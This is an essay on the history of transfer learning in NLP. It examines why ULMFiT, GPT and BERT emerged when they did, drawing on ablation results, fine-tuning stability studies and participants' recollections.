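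Howard and Ruder did all this twice, with one network reading forwards and one backwards, and averaged the two classifiers' predictions. This beat the previous best results on six data sets. Error fell by 22% on IMDb, 24% on the AG news-topic set and 18% on a two-class set of Yelp reviews. It fell by between 2% and 8% on the other three, though the gain on TREC-6, where the task is to classify questions by type, was not statistically significant. With 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews.

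### What each part contributed

Howard and Ruder removed or replaced one part of the method at a time and measured the error rate on examples held out from the training sets, using only the forward network.

| Version | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |
| No Wikipedia stage | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
| Language model without tuned dropout | 5.98 | 7.41 | 5.76 |
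| No training on the task's text before classification | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning of the language model | 5.86 | 6.54 | 5.61 |
| Plain fine-tuning of the classifier | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Classifier trained from scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |

Plain fine-tuning trains every layer at the same rate, without the slanted schedule or gradual unfreezing. On IMDb it achieved about three-fifths of the full method's improvement over training from scratch. Most of the rest came from the schedule. With gradual unfreezing alone, the error was 6.37%, and adding the schedule cut it to 5.04%. Layer-wise rates then lowered it to 5.00%, a difference of one review in the 2,500 held out. Howard and Ruder did not try the schedule without unfreezing, so a simpler recipe might have done nearly as well.

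The plain classifier reached its lowest error on IMDb after a single pass through the training data, then got worse. Howard and Ruder blame both catastrophic forgetting and overfitting, but either could produce the same error curve. Testing whether the fine-tuned network could still predict words would measure forgetting more directly.

Pretraining on Wikipedia helped little on IMDb but a great deal on TREC-6. IMDb has about 18 million words of its own text outside the test set, from which a network can learn much of what it needs. Skipping the second stage, which trains on that text, raised the error three times as much as skipping Wikipedia. TREC-6 has about 5,500 questions averaging 11 words, or 60,000 words in all.

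### Technique or general text

On the IMDb test set, ULMFiT got 4.6% of reviews wrong, while Dai and Le's language-model version got 7.64% wrong. Howard and Ruder credit the three-point difference to general text and fine-tuning technique together, but their results allow a rough division:

| Source of the improvement | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging forward and backward networks | 0.72 | 24% |
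| Wikipedia pretraining | 0.63 | 21% |
| Everything else: dropout, classifier design, fine-tuning methods | 1.71 | 56% |

The averaging figure comes from test errors of 5.30% for one network and 4.58% for two. The Wikipedia figure depends on the difference on held-out reviews carrying over to the test set, and that difference is only 16 reviews in 2,500. The remaining 1.71 points cannot be split further. Going back to untuned dropout, plain language-model fine-tuning and plain classifier fine-tuning would raise the error by 3.71 points if the separate increases added up. That is more than 1.71, so the techniques' effects must partly overlap.

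About four-fifths of the improvement on IMDb therefore came from technique in a broad sense, and one-fifth from general text. Dai and Le reported no result for TREC-6, but the ablations suggest that general text mattered more than technique there. Removing Wikipedia worsened the result by five points, while reverting to plain classifier fine-tuning worsened it by just over one.

The version without Wikipedia is the most relevant to 2015, because it presumably learned from the same reviews as Dai and Le's network. Its error of 5.63% is well below the 6.51% Johnson and Zhang reported that year, even allowing for a slightly higher error on the test set. A laboratory that knew Howard and Ruder's techniques could have set a clear record on film reviews without any general corpus. The comparison lacks a test of plain fine-tuning without Wikipedia, which would show how much of Dai and Le's disadvantage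 came from fine-tuning and how much from their older LSTM.

### A remedy from 2016

Fourteen months before ULMFiT, Google researchers had published a way to counter forgetting during fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, which Quoc Le co-wrote, identifies the problem and addresses it by having the network keep predicting words in plain text while it learns the new task. In English-to-German translation, the pretrained LSTM scored 24.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 22.7 for the best earlier single system. Removing word prediction from fine-tuning lowered the score by about two points, as much as removing pretraining did.

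The pretraining text and the test sentences were both news, but results remained strong when the researchers pretrained on Wikipedia instead. So by November 2016 a group at Google had fine-tuned LSTMs pretrained on a general corpus and knew how to preserve what the models had learned in pretraining. The group used the method for translation and summarisation, not for classifying text.

It would have worked for classification as well. Chronopoulou, Baziotis and Potamianos (2019), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Transfer Learning from Pretrained Language Models*, pretrained a two-layer LSTM on 20 million tweets and fine-tuned it on the sum of two errors:

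L = L(task) + γ × L(language model)

The weight γ on the language-model term falls from 0.2 to 0.1 during training. Plain fine-tuning scored 38.3 on recognising emotions in people's descriptions of their experiences. Adding the language-model term raised this to 40.9, and gradual unfreezing raised it to 45.8. ULMFiT, pretrained on tweets, scored 40.2. The simpler method beat ULMFiT on all five tasks tested, although the margin was small on two. Its classifier also had an extra LSTM layer with attention, which probably helped, since even plain fine-tuning with that classifier beat the tweet-trained ULMFiT on three tasks. ULMFiT's techniques were evidently not the only ones that worked.

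### The simpler recipes of GPT and BERT

The main objection to Howard and Ruder's explanation is that GPT and BERT succeeded within months using much simpler fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues trained all of GPT's weights together, usually for three passes through the labelled data. They kept word prediction as a second objective, but in their ablation GPT's average GLUE score was slightly higher without it (75.0 against 74.7). BERT's standard recipe also trains every layer at one low rate for about three passes.

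ULMFiT's techniques did little to help BERT or T5. In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) gave each layer of the smaller BERT 95% of the learning rate of the layer above. This lowered the IMDb error from 5.42% to 5.40%, or five reviews in 25,000, and a steeper reduction between layers raised it. ULMFiT's ratio would hardly make sense in a twelve-layer network, where the bottom layer would learn about 37,000 times more slowly than the top one. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, gradual unfreezing lowered T5's average GLUE score from 83.28 to 82.50, although a better-tuned schedule might have done better.

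However, BERT's recipe includes a close match to the slanted triangular schedule, the technique that seems to have helped ULMFiT most on IMDb. BERT's learning rate rises for the first tenth of the steps and then falls linearly. The maximum rate also has to be low. Sun and colleagues found that BERT forgot less of its pretraining at a rate of 0.00002, and that it could not learn its training examples at 0.0004.

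ULMFiT's second stage also remained useful for BERT, a transformer pretrained on more than thirty times as much text. The smaller BERT's error rate was 5.40%, worse than ULMFiT's 4.6%, but it fell to 4.37% when Sun and colleagues first trained the model to predict words in the reviews. The comparison slightly favours ULMFiT, which averaged two networks and could process whole reviews, while BERT's input left out part of about one review in eight.

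### Why BERT was easier to adapt

LSTMs appear to have needed more careful fine-tuning than transformers. Peters and colleagues found ELMo's LSTM "initially difficult" to fine-tune, and their best versions used the slanted learning-rate schedule, different learning rates for different layers, and sometimes gradual unfreezing. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT model in the standard way. For both models, they compared fine-tuning with using frozen features.

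| Task | ELMo frozen | ELMo fine-tuned | BERT frozen | BERT fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and organisations | 91.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| SST-2: film-review sentences | 91.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 79.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 76.0 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 75.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 |

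Even with ULMFiT's techniques, fine-tuning ELMo was no better than using its frozen features on most tasks, and on MNLI it was three points worse. Fine-tuned ELMo also needed an added attention mechanism to compare sentence pairs, which BERT did not. Without it, ELMo's STS-B score on development data dropped from 80.2 to 38.5.

The transformer's ability to compare two sentences probably explains part of this contrast. BERT's pretraining may also have helped, since it included judging whether one passage followed another, which is similar to these tasks. Size does not explain the contrast, because ELMo's LSTM layers and the smaller BERT's transformer layers have similar numbers of weights.

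### Unstable runs in the larger BERT

Researchers saw no instability when fine-tuning the smaller BERT, but the larger one sometimes learned nothing from small data sets. Devlin and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning it several times and keeping the run that did best on development data. This suggests that larger transformers were not what made fine-tuning easy, since the larger BERT should then have been easier to train.

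Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested whether forgetting caused these failures. They restored the pretrained weights of failed networks one layer at a time, starting from the top. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability to predict words, so the damage was confined to the upper layers. Successful runs had also forgotten some of what they learned in pretraining, but much less. The failed networks had not learned the new task either, which suggests that forgetting was a consequence of the failure. The gradients reaching the lower layers had shrunk almost to nothing, so only the top of the network was still changing.

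A small omission in BERT's training code contributed to this. BERT used Adam, a standard training algorithm that normally reduces its first steps by a correction factor:

α(t) = α × √(1 − 0.999^t) ÷ (1 − 0.9^t)

Adam's bias correction multiplies the intended learning rate by a factor that is about 0.3 at the first step and still only 0.8 after 1,000 steps. BERT's code left this correction out. Three passes through a data set as small as RTE take only about 470 steps, so the network trained at too high a rate throughout. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also identifies this omission as one of the main causes of instability.

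Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. Over 25 runs, the average RTE score rose from 50.9, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer, to 67.3. The best run improved much less, from 67.5 to 71.1. Devlin and colleagues' method of restarting fine-tuning and keeping the best run was therefore crude but workable, and BERT set its records in 2018 before anyone had explained why its fine-tuning sometimes failed.

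### Forgetting in larger networks

Later research is divided on whether larger networks forget less. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites work in which larger pretrained networks forgot less. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study of language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which the larger models forgot more. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models of every size tested lost earlier skills when they learned to answer science questions well.

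The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes evidence that longer training removes the benefit of size. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that forgetting in the Pythia language models fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of prediction error) with 160 million parameters to 0.1 with 12 billion. But the larger models had seen less new text per parameter, and they also forgot when given more.

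ULMFiT was also fine-tuned for much longer than BERT. Its classifier made 50 passes through the IMDb reviews, or about nine words of training text for each of its 33 million parameters. Sun and colleagues gave BERT at most four passes, or about a quarter of a token per parameter. BERT may have needed less protection against forgetting its pretraining because it had less opportunity to forget. But brief training alone was not enough for ULMFiT's LSTM. With plain fine-tuning, its error rate was lowest after one pass and was still 6.87%.

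Fine-tuning knowledge therefore passes the but-for test for text classification. A laboratory with Howard and Ruder's techniques in 2015 could probably have produced something close to ULMFiT with the computation and text it already had, but probably not GPT. Howard and Ruder expected that entailment and question answering might need new fine-tuning methods, and the ELMo results on sentence pairs support this. A laboratory with a transformer, however, could have found a workable recipe by trying a few learning rates and repeating failed runs.

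## The case that researchers were looking elsewhere

ULMFiT needed only a modest LSTM, a selection of Wikipedia articles and some careful experiments with fine-tuning. Jeremy Howard says nobody built it sooner because experts thought trying would be a waste of time.

In a 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The End of Finetuning*, Jeremy Howard said he had wondered whether he could train a language model on all of Wikipedia and then fine-tune it for other tasks. He asked his friends in NLP, and they all told him it "definitely won't work", which he says is why he took so long to try. They argued that language is far more complicated than vision. Another objection was the grounding problem, the philosophical argument that a system trained only on words cannot connect them with the things they refer to. When Howard ran the experiment, he had a record on the IMDB film reviews within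 hours.

Howard says he also suggested the idea to Stephen Merity, whose AWD-LSTM he later used, and that both Merity and Alec Radford, GPT's lead author, doubted it would work. About two years earlier, Howard had told an audience at KDD, a data-mining conference, that language would have its own version of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to pretrain most vision networks. He recalls that people asked questions afterwards but nobody followed it up.

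This is one participant's recollection, five years later, of a dispute in which he turned out to be right, and some details are unreliable. In a later interview with Tim Scarfe, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard says he trained the Wikipedia model overnight, probably on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, but that graphics card went on sale eight months after ULMFiT appeared. He also says that hardly anyone thought about transfer learning, the reuse of a network trained on one task for another, which is different from saying that experts had considered the idea and rejected it.

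The advice from Howard's friends probably didn't delay ULMFiT by much. Merity and colleagues published the AWD-LSTM in August 2017, only five months before ULMFiT. Without the AWD-LSTM's tuned dropout, ULMFiT got 5.98% of held-out IMDB reviews wrong, about the same as the record error rate from 2016. If Howard had gone ahead a year earlier, he might have had only a respectable result.

### Transfer between labelled tasks

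Sceptics could cite *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, in which Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) tested whether a network trained on one labelled task helps with another. They trained an LSTM to judge sentiment on 550,000 examples from film reviews, then copied its weights into networks for two smaller data sets, the Rotten Tomatoes reviews and the question set that ULMFiT later used as TREC-6. They also trained a convolutional network on SNLI, a large entailment data set, and transferred it to SICK, a smaller one, and to MRPC, where the task is to spot paraphrases.

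| Target task | Same kind of task as the source? | No transfer | Word vectors only | Word vectors and hidden layers | The same, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 75.1 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 78.8 |
| SICK | yes | 70.9 | 71.0 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| TREC-6 | no | 90.8 | 92.6 | 90.4 | 55.6 |
| MRPC | no | 69.0 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 66.4 |

(The figures are percentages of correct answers. The networks without transfer started from word2vec vectors, and every network had a new output layer.)

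Transfer added five or six points when the two tasks were of the same kind, but transferring the hidden layers between different kinds of task worked no better than starting them from random weights. The frozen sentiment network was nearly useless for classifying questions, and the frozen entailment network did no better on MRPC than always giving the more common answer.

Mou and colleagues called these results "rather frustrating" and contrasted them with image recognition, where even the upper layers of a network usually transfer well. They suggested that language differs because a pixel carries little meaning by itself while a word already has a meaning, so differences between language tasks matter from the lowest layers up. They also reexamined the 2008 work of Collobert and Weston, which many people took as a success for transfer. Nearly all its improvement in labelling who did what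 to whom came from word vectors, and training on three other labelled tasks added at most 0.21 points beyond that.

But all the source tasks in these experiments had labels, and none of them was language modeling. A network trained only to judge film reviews can ignore the difference between a question about a place and a question about a number, whereas a language model has to learn it because different words follow "Where" and "How many".

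One of their results suggests that specialisation was part of the problem. Transfer from SNLI to SICK peaked at 79.0% accuracy after only two passes through SNLI. Further training raised accuracy on SNLI but lowered it on SICK by about 2.7 points. The film-review experiment showed no decline, and they could not explain the difference. Later, pretraining on Wikipedia nearly halved ULMFiT's error on the question set where transfer from sentiment had failed.

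Some attempts to use language models before ULMFiT had been discouraging. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, the 2016 Google paper on translation, describes two of them. In 2015 Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues combined a language model with an already trained translation network and gained little. Subhashini Venugopalan and colleagues tried a similar combination for describing videos, but ready-made word vectors helped more. The Google team suspected that these systems added the language model too late, after the last layer, and so lost most of what its lower layers had learned. A reader who saw only the scores could reasonably have concluded that language models had little to offer.

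### Vision keeps only labelled pretraining

Other fields had already tried unlabelled pretraining and largely given it up. From 2006, researchers often trained each layer of a deep network to reconstruct its input before using any labels. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition with a network that started from random weights and learned from labelled photographs alone. They left out unlabelled pretraining to keep the experiments simple, though they expected it would have helped. Researchers mostly trained later image classifiers without it too.

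*Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* describes a similar change in speech recognition. George Dahl and colleagues found in 2012 that pretraining on unlabelled data improved speech networks, but systems from 2015 and 2016 no longer needed it. The Google team guessed that reconstructing the input had been too easy a task to teach the networks much.

Vision researchers still pretrained, but on ImageNet's labels, and they reused the network for other tasks with great success. NLP researchers who wanted to copy them therefore seemed to need a labelled data set that could play the same role. Howard instead learned from vision that fine-tuning works, and pretrained on unlabelled text.

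It is unclear how much the retreat in vision and speech discouraged work on text. The Google team mentions the speech results only to contrast them with its own success. Learning without labels also remained popular. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2017 Venue Overview* counts 490 submissions to that year's conference, a major one for neural networks. Of these, 87 had "unsupervised learning" as a keyword and 66 had "supervised learning". But "unsupervised learning" covers much besides pretraining, including programs that generate images.

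### Word vectors, attention and sentence encoders

Meanwhile, much NLP research went into improving purpose-built networks that started from word vectors. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers and counted citations in the field's main archive. In 2019, when BERT was already out, 21% of the papers still cited the GloVe word vectors. The interviewees described a recurring pattern in which an influential paper leads many researchers to apply its method to one task after another.

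Many of the new networks, such as those that used attention to compare two sentences, had no separate encoder that other tasks could reuse.

Researchers who wanted a reusable network mostly tried to build sentence encoders, and the most successful encoders were trained on labeled data. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017), Conneau, Kiela and colleagues introduced InferSent, explicitly following the example of ImageNet. They trained a bidirectional LSTM on SNLI's 570,000 sentence pairs. They represented each sentence as a vector of 4,096 numbers by taking the largest value of each LSTM output across the sentence. They then froze the network and trained simple classifiers on the vectors, as the Toronto group had done with Skip-Thought.

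| Task | Skip-Thought | LSTM with random weights | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: favourable? | 76.5 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Product reviews: favourable? | 80.1 | 81.3 | 84.6 |
| Subjective or objective? | 93.6 | 89.6 | 92.1 |
| Opinion phrases: positive? | 87.1 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| What type of question? | 92.2 | 85.8 | 88.7 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 73.0 | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| SICK: does one sentence follow from another? | 82.3 | 83.4 | 86.3 |

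InferSent beat Skip-Thought on five of seven tasks. It trained in less than a day on one GPU, whereas the best version of Skip-Thought took a month. Conneau and colleagues concluded that a small amount of good labelled data could work better than a much larger amount of unlabelled text.

The middle column, which gives scores for an LSTM with random, untrained weights, weakens this conclusion. That LSTM also beat Skip-Thought on five of the seven tasks. Both it and InferSent used GloVe vectors computed from 840 billion tokens of unlabelled web text. The comparison of 570,000 labelled pairs with Skip-Thought's 64 million sentences leaves out that text. Training on SNLI added between one and three points to what the word vectors already provided.

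Conneau and colleagues showed that labels beat some rather weak ways of learning from plain text, but they did not compare InferSent with a language model, frozen or fine-tuned. People remembered the broader claim. In December 2018, two months after BERT, *e-SNLI* (2018) still cited InferSent's results as encouragement for the idea that labels can be worth more than larger unlabelled collections.

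In 2017, Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce tried another kind of human-made data. Their system, CoVe, used frozen features from an LSTM trained to translate sentences. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2017), one reviewer told them to cite Google's paper on language-model pretraining, and another wanted a comparison with an LSTM pretrained that way. Howard and Ruder report CoVe's error on IMDB as 8.2%. Dai and Le had reached 7.24% two years earlier, although pretraining on film reviews gave their network an advantage.

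### What Google did with the idea

Dai and Le's paper was well received in 2015. In the reviews NeurIPS has published, one reviewer expected others to adopt the method and thought the paper was "destined to have impact". Adrian Colyer summarised the method in June 2016 on his blog about computer science papers. Dai and Le each later worked on a follow-up at Google.

Dai's follow-up was *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, written with Takeru Miyato and Ian Goodfellow and posted in May 2016. They pretrained an LSTM on each task's own text, as before, and added a new safeguard against overfitting. For each training example, the program finds the small change to the word vectors that would most damage the classifier's answer, then trains the classifier to answer correctly anyway. With g for the gradient of the log probability of the correct label with respect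 to the word vectors, and ε for the permitted size of the change, the change is:

r = −ε × g ÷ ‖g‖

A second version needs no labels. It looks for the change that would most alter the classifier's prediction, whatever that prediction is, and trains the classifier to keep its prediction steady. The unlabelled reviews can therefore help during fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The table gives error rates, with the best result from the versions tried.

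| Data set | Best earlier result they cite | Pretraining alone | Pretraining with the new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 5.94 | 7.39 | 5.91 |
| Amazon electronics reviews | 5.55 | 6.24 | 5.40 |
| Reuters news topics | 7.15 | 7.40 | 6.68 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 16.7 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| DBpedia | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Pretraining alone did not match the earlier record on any of the five data sets, but combined with the new methods it beat all five records, sometimes narrowly. The LSTM had 1,024 units, the same as in 2015. For a group that wanted lower error on these tests, better protection against overfitting was a more obvious next step than a larger network or a general corpus, and it required fewer resources.

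They also noticed that after ordinary fine-tuning, "bad" was still the third-closest word to "good", since both words can describe the same nouns. Next-word prediction had taught the network how people use the two words, but much less about the opinions those words express. The new methods pushed "bad" down to 19th or 21st place.

Le's follow-up, with Prajit Ramachandran and Peter Liu, was the translation work of November 2016 described in the previous section. Each language model was an LSTM with 4,096 units, and the team had over a billion tokens of news text in English and as much again in German. They trained the models for a week on 32 graphics processors, or 5,376 processor-hours. GPT later took about 5,760, although on newer and faster processors.

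Pretraining raised the English-to-German score from 21.3 to 24.0 on the 2014 test and from 24.3 to 27.0 on the 2015 test. It helped more when labelled data were scarce, with a gain on validation data of 2.0 points using all the translated sentences and 3.8 points using a fifth of them. The gains required plain text from outside the translation data, since pretraining only on the sentences in that data was no better than not pretraining.

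The results on summarising news articles were weaker. The pretrained system only matched an earlier one that used word vectors and scored about three points below the best. However, when a person rated pairs of summaries for 200 articles, they rated the pretrained system's summary higher 83 times and the other system's higher 29 times.

*Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* appeared at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, in September 2017. By then Google had spent two years developing Dai and Le's method, so the method had not been neglected. But both projects stayed within narrow settings, and neither paper reports fine-tuning a language model on entailment, paraphrase or question answering.

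### Ignorance, disbelief and incentives

Some researchers did not know about the method. Howard admits with some embarrassment that he had missed Dai and Le's paper, and neither Mou and colleagues nor Conneau and colleagues cite it. The Google translation team called it one of the "rare studies" to show that such pretraining helps. But lack of awareness cannot explain the delay at OpenAI and Google, which later built GPT and BERT, because Dai and Le worked at Google and Goodfellow listed OpenAI as his affiliation on the 2016 paper.

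The evidence that researchers doubted language-model pretraining is better, though much of it comes from Howard. The published doubts were mostly about transfer between labelled tasks or about frozen sentence vectors, and did not show that a fine-tuned language model would fail. *A Practitioners' Guide to Transfer Learning for Text Classification* (2018), published in the same month as ULMFiT, called transfer learning in NLP "fairly unexplored", which suggests that the field had not tested the idea enough to reject it. Le's group clearly believed in language-model pretraining, since it used 32 processors for a week.

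Researchers may have doubted only that a general corpus would help with understanding tasks. Howard, who says he has not asked Le, assumes that Dai and Le never thought of using one. That is unlikely, because a reviewer asked them about Wikipedia in 2015 and Le's group pretrained on it the following year.

Incentives are the explanation that best fits Google's record. One of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said the typical paper has to gain "another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table". Dai's group did this on all five of its data sets, and Le's group did it in translation, though not in summarisation. Their papers were complete without a general model, and testing one on many tasks would have taken longer and might have produced no records. Practical obstacles also made such a project less attractive. One interviewee said that before shared software became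 common, researchers spent about 90% of their time reimplementing other people's papers.

This evidence is indirect, since the interviews took place in 2022 and 2023 and were about the field in general. Another interviewee complained that reviewers punish work that breaks with current methods. But the reviewers of Dai and Le's paper were enthusiastic, unlike the ones Devlin imagines, so reviewers do not seem to have blocked the general model. Researchers could get published without building one, so they had little reason to take the risk.

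Howard had different incentives. He was running a free course that taught transfer learning from its first lesson so that people without large computers could use neural networks. He says he had not planned to write a paper about ULMFiT until Ruder, then a doctoral student, offered to write it with him.

If Google had been more interested in general models, it might have tried its English language model on understanding tasks in late 2016, at little extra cost. But the first results might have been discouraging, and a group that tried plain fine-tuning then could easily have gone back to translation. When the ELMo team fine-tuned a similar LSTM on sentence pairs in 2019, fine-tuning did worse than using frozen features, even with ULMFiT's techniques.

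## Why five systems appeared within fifteen months

Google's 2016 translation work had no immediate successor in language understanding. Between August 2017 and October 2018, five teams each published a system that reused the upper layers of a pretrained network, as well as its word vectors, for new tasks.

| System | Developers | Paper or announcement online | Pretraining task | Use in new tasks |
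|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Salesforce | 1 August 2017 | translation | frozen features |
| ULMFiT | Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder | 18 January 2018 | next word | fine-tuning |
| ELMo | Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington | 15 February 2018 | next word, in both directions | frozen features |
| GPT | OpenAI | 11 June 2018 | next word | fine-tuning |
| BERT | Google | 11 October 2018 | hidden words | fine-tuning |

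Two of the five systems were public earlier in another form. The ELMo team submitted its paper to the ICLR conference, whose reviewing site posted an anonymous draft on 27 October 2017. Howard taught ULMFiT's method in his online course before Ruder persuaded him to publish it. Howard told Latent Space that he thought ELMo arrived quite a few months after his first ULMFiT example, but the October draft makes this doubtful.

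### Shared conditions or a chain of influence

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that most scientific discoveries are multiple, in that several people make them independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. He thought that even when only one person published a discovery, others were often close behind and dropped their work when they saw the result in print. In his view, once a field has the necessary knowledge and tools, someone will make the discovery, and who does so matters little.

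If the five teams worked independently, something they all needed, such as cheaper computation or better software, probably became available around 2017. If instead one early success led other teams to try the method, nothing else need have changed in 2017, and the method might have spread just as quickly from a convincing result in 2015.

Knowing what each team had already built and read is more helpful for understanding the timing than comparing publication dates. Dates can't settle the question, because two teams may start at the same time and publish months apart. Three projects from 2017 provide much of this background, and two of them came out in April, before the transformer.

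### TagLM

Matthew Peters, later ELMo's lead author, and three colleagues at the Allen Institute built TagLM to label words in a sentence, for instance as parts of people's names. Their tagger had two recurrent layers, each reading in both directions. Between the layers they added the outputs of two frozen language models, one reading forwards and one backwards. For word k, the second layer received three vectors joined end to end:

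input(k) = (first layer's output at k, forward model's output at k, backward model's output at k)

The tagger learned from labelled sentences as usual, while the language models stayed as they were.

The TagLM team reused an existing model as the larger of its two language models, the forward one. Rafal Józefowicz and colleagues at Google had trained it on the One Billion Word Benchmark in 2016, to set a record in predicting words, and then released it. Erdem (2022), in *Pretraining Language Models*, a set of lecture slides based largely on one of Alec Radford's lectures, reports that the training took three weeks on 32 graphics processors. That is about 16,000 processor-hours, nearly three times what GPT took, though on slower processors.

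TagLM scored an F1 of 91.93 on a standard test of finding names in news stories, according to course slides from Stanford (2020). F1 combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its answers that are right. A strong 2016 tagger without a language model had scored 91.21. ELMo later reached 92.22 using features from every layer instead of only the top one.

TagLM's improvement was small, and its team tested it only on labelling words. But it showed that a language model trained on general news could help with a task whose data set dated from 2003. Google had released that language model in 2016, so anyone could have tried the same thing from then on.

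### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI's project began with a single kind of text, Amazon product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Józefowicz (who had moved from Google) and Ilya Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte, roughly the next letter, in about 80 million reviews. The network was an LSTM variant with 4,096 units. Erdem says training took a month on four graphics processors, and notes that the network was still far too small to fit all that text.

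They then froze the network, ran labelled reviews through it, and trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 numbers it held at the end of each one. The training minimised

classification error + λ × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |w4096|)

where the w's are the classifier's weights. The second term penalises every weight that is not zero, so the classifier keeps only the numbers it really needs. One of them turned out to carry most of the information about whether a review was favourable. Using that number alone, the classifier got 92.3% of the IMDB film reviews right, and with all 4,096 it got 92.9%. On single sentences from film reviews it scored 91.8%, against an earlier record of 90.2%.

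The IMDB result was about as good as Dai and Le's best in 2015, but the network had not been fine-tuned or pretrained on any IMDB reviews. Although sentiment was not a training objective, the network had learned to track it because doing so helped predict the next letter of a review.

Radford and his co-authors were cautious about applying the method more widely. They wrote that it was unrealistic to expect a network trained on BookCorpus, a book collection dominated by romance and fantasy, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. Radford trained GPT on the same collection a year later.

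### CoVe

The Salesforce system did not use a language model. Bryan McCann and colleagues trained an LSTM network to translate English into German on up to seven million pairs of sentences, then kept the half that reads English. Each word in a new task got two vectors, one fixed and one that depended on the rest of the sentence:

input(word) = (GloVe vector, output of the translation network at that word)

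McCann and colleagues reasoned that a network must represent a sentence's meaning to translate it. They fed the joined vectors into a classification network, which rated film-review sentences on a five-level scale with 53.7% accuracy, a record that ELMo broke within months.

CoVe needed human translations, which are far scarcer than plain text. Its team at Salesforce was well placed to try plain text instead. The company had a method of giving pretrained features to many tasks and one of the best language models of its size, AWD-LSTM, which Stephen Merity and two Salesforce colleagues published within a week of CoVe. Richard Socher co-authored both papers. But Howard pretrained AWD-LSTM on Wikipedia and fine-tuned it.

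### Where GPT came from

OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*, is the only account the GPT team gave at the time. It opens by presenting the method as a combination of two existing ideas, transformers and unsupervised pretraining, and notes that many people had already explored the second. OpenAI wrote that it had developed the approach "following our sentiment neuron work" and now wanted to know whether one model, pretrained once, could be fine-tuned for many tasks. It also credited Dai and Le and ULMFiT.

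Seven years later, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman still gave the sentiment neuron as the starting point. According to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025), he said this result, rather than any earlier theory that scale would work, set the company's direction.

Howard gives ULMFiT a much larger part in GPT's origin. After GPT came out, he arranged a conversation with Radford and a *New York Times* reporter, who asked how GPT had come about. In Howard's 2023 retelling to Latent Space, Radford answered that he had not tried pretraining on a large general corpus because he was fairly sure it would not work. Then, he said, he read the ULMFiT paper, saw that it did, and did the same thing on a larger scale.

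In a *New Yorker* article about OpenAI's chief executive, Neil starts the story with the transformer. According to Neil, Radford began experimenting with the architecture soon after Google's researchers invented it in 2017, and decided to train his model on unpublished books. Neil does not mention ULMFiT in this part of the story.

These accounts disagree about what Radford was doing in the second half of 2017. OpenAI's post suggests steady progress from the sentiment neuron onwards, while Howard says Radford didn't work on general text until January 2018. Neil says Radford was already working on transformers, but does not date the decision to use books. OpenAI's post is first-hand and was written at the time, though a company announcing a product has reason to stress its own earlier work. Howard described Radford's thinking second-hand, five years later, and his account reflects well on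 ULMFiT.

Still, the part of Howard's story that sounds most self-serving has independent support. Radford wrote in April 2017 that he did not expect training on books to help with reviews, but he had changed his mind by June 2018. He named CoVe, ELMo and ULMFiT as inspirations in his tweet announcing GPT, which one of the podcast's hosts read out to Howard. Of the three, only ULMFiT fine-tuned a language model pretrained on a general corpus.

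The dates also leave enough time for GPT to have been started after the ULMFiT paper appeared. GPT came out 144 days later, and pretraining took 30 of those days. The remaining sixteen weeks were a short time to write the software, prepare the books and fine-tune on twelve data sets, but OpenAI said it had done very little tuning. If Radford had been using transformers since 2017, much of the software would already have existed.

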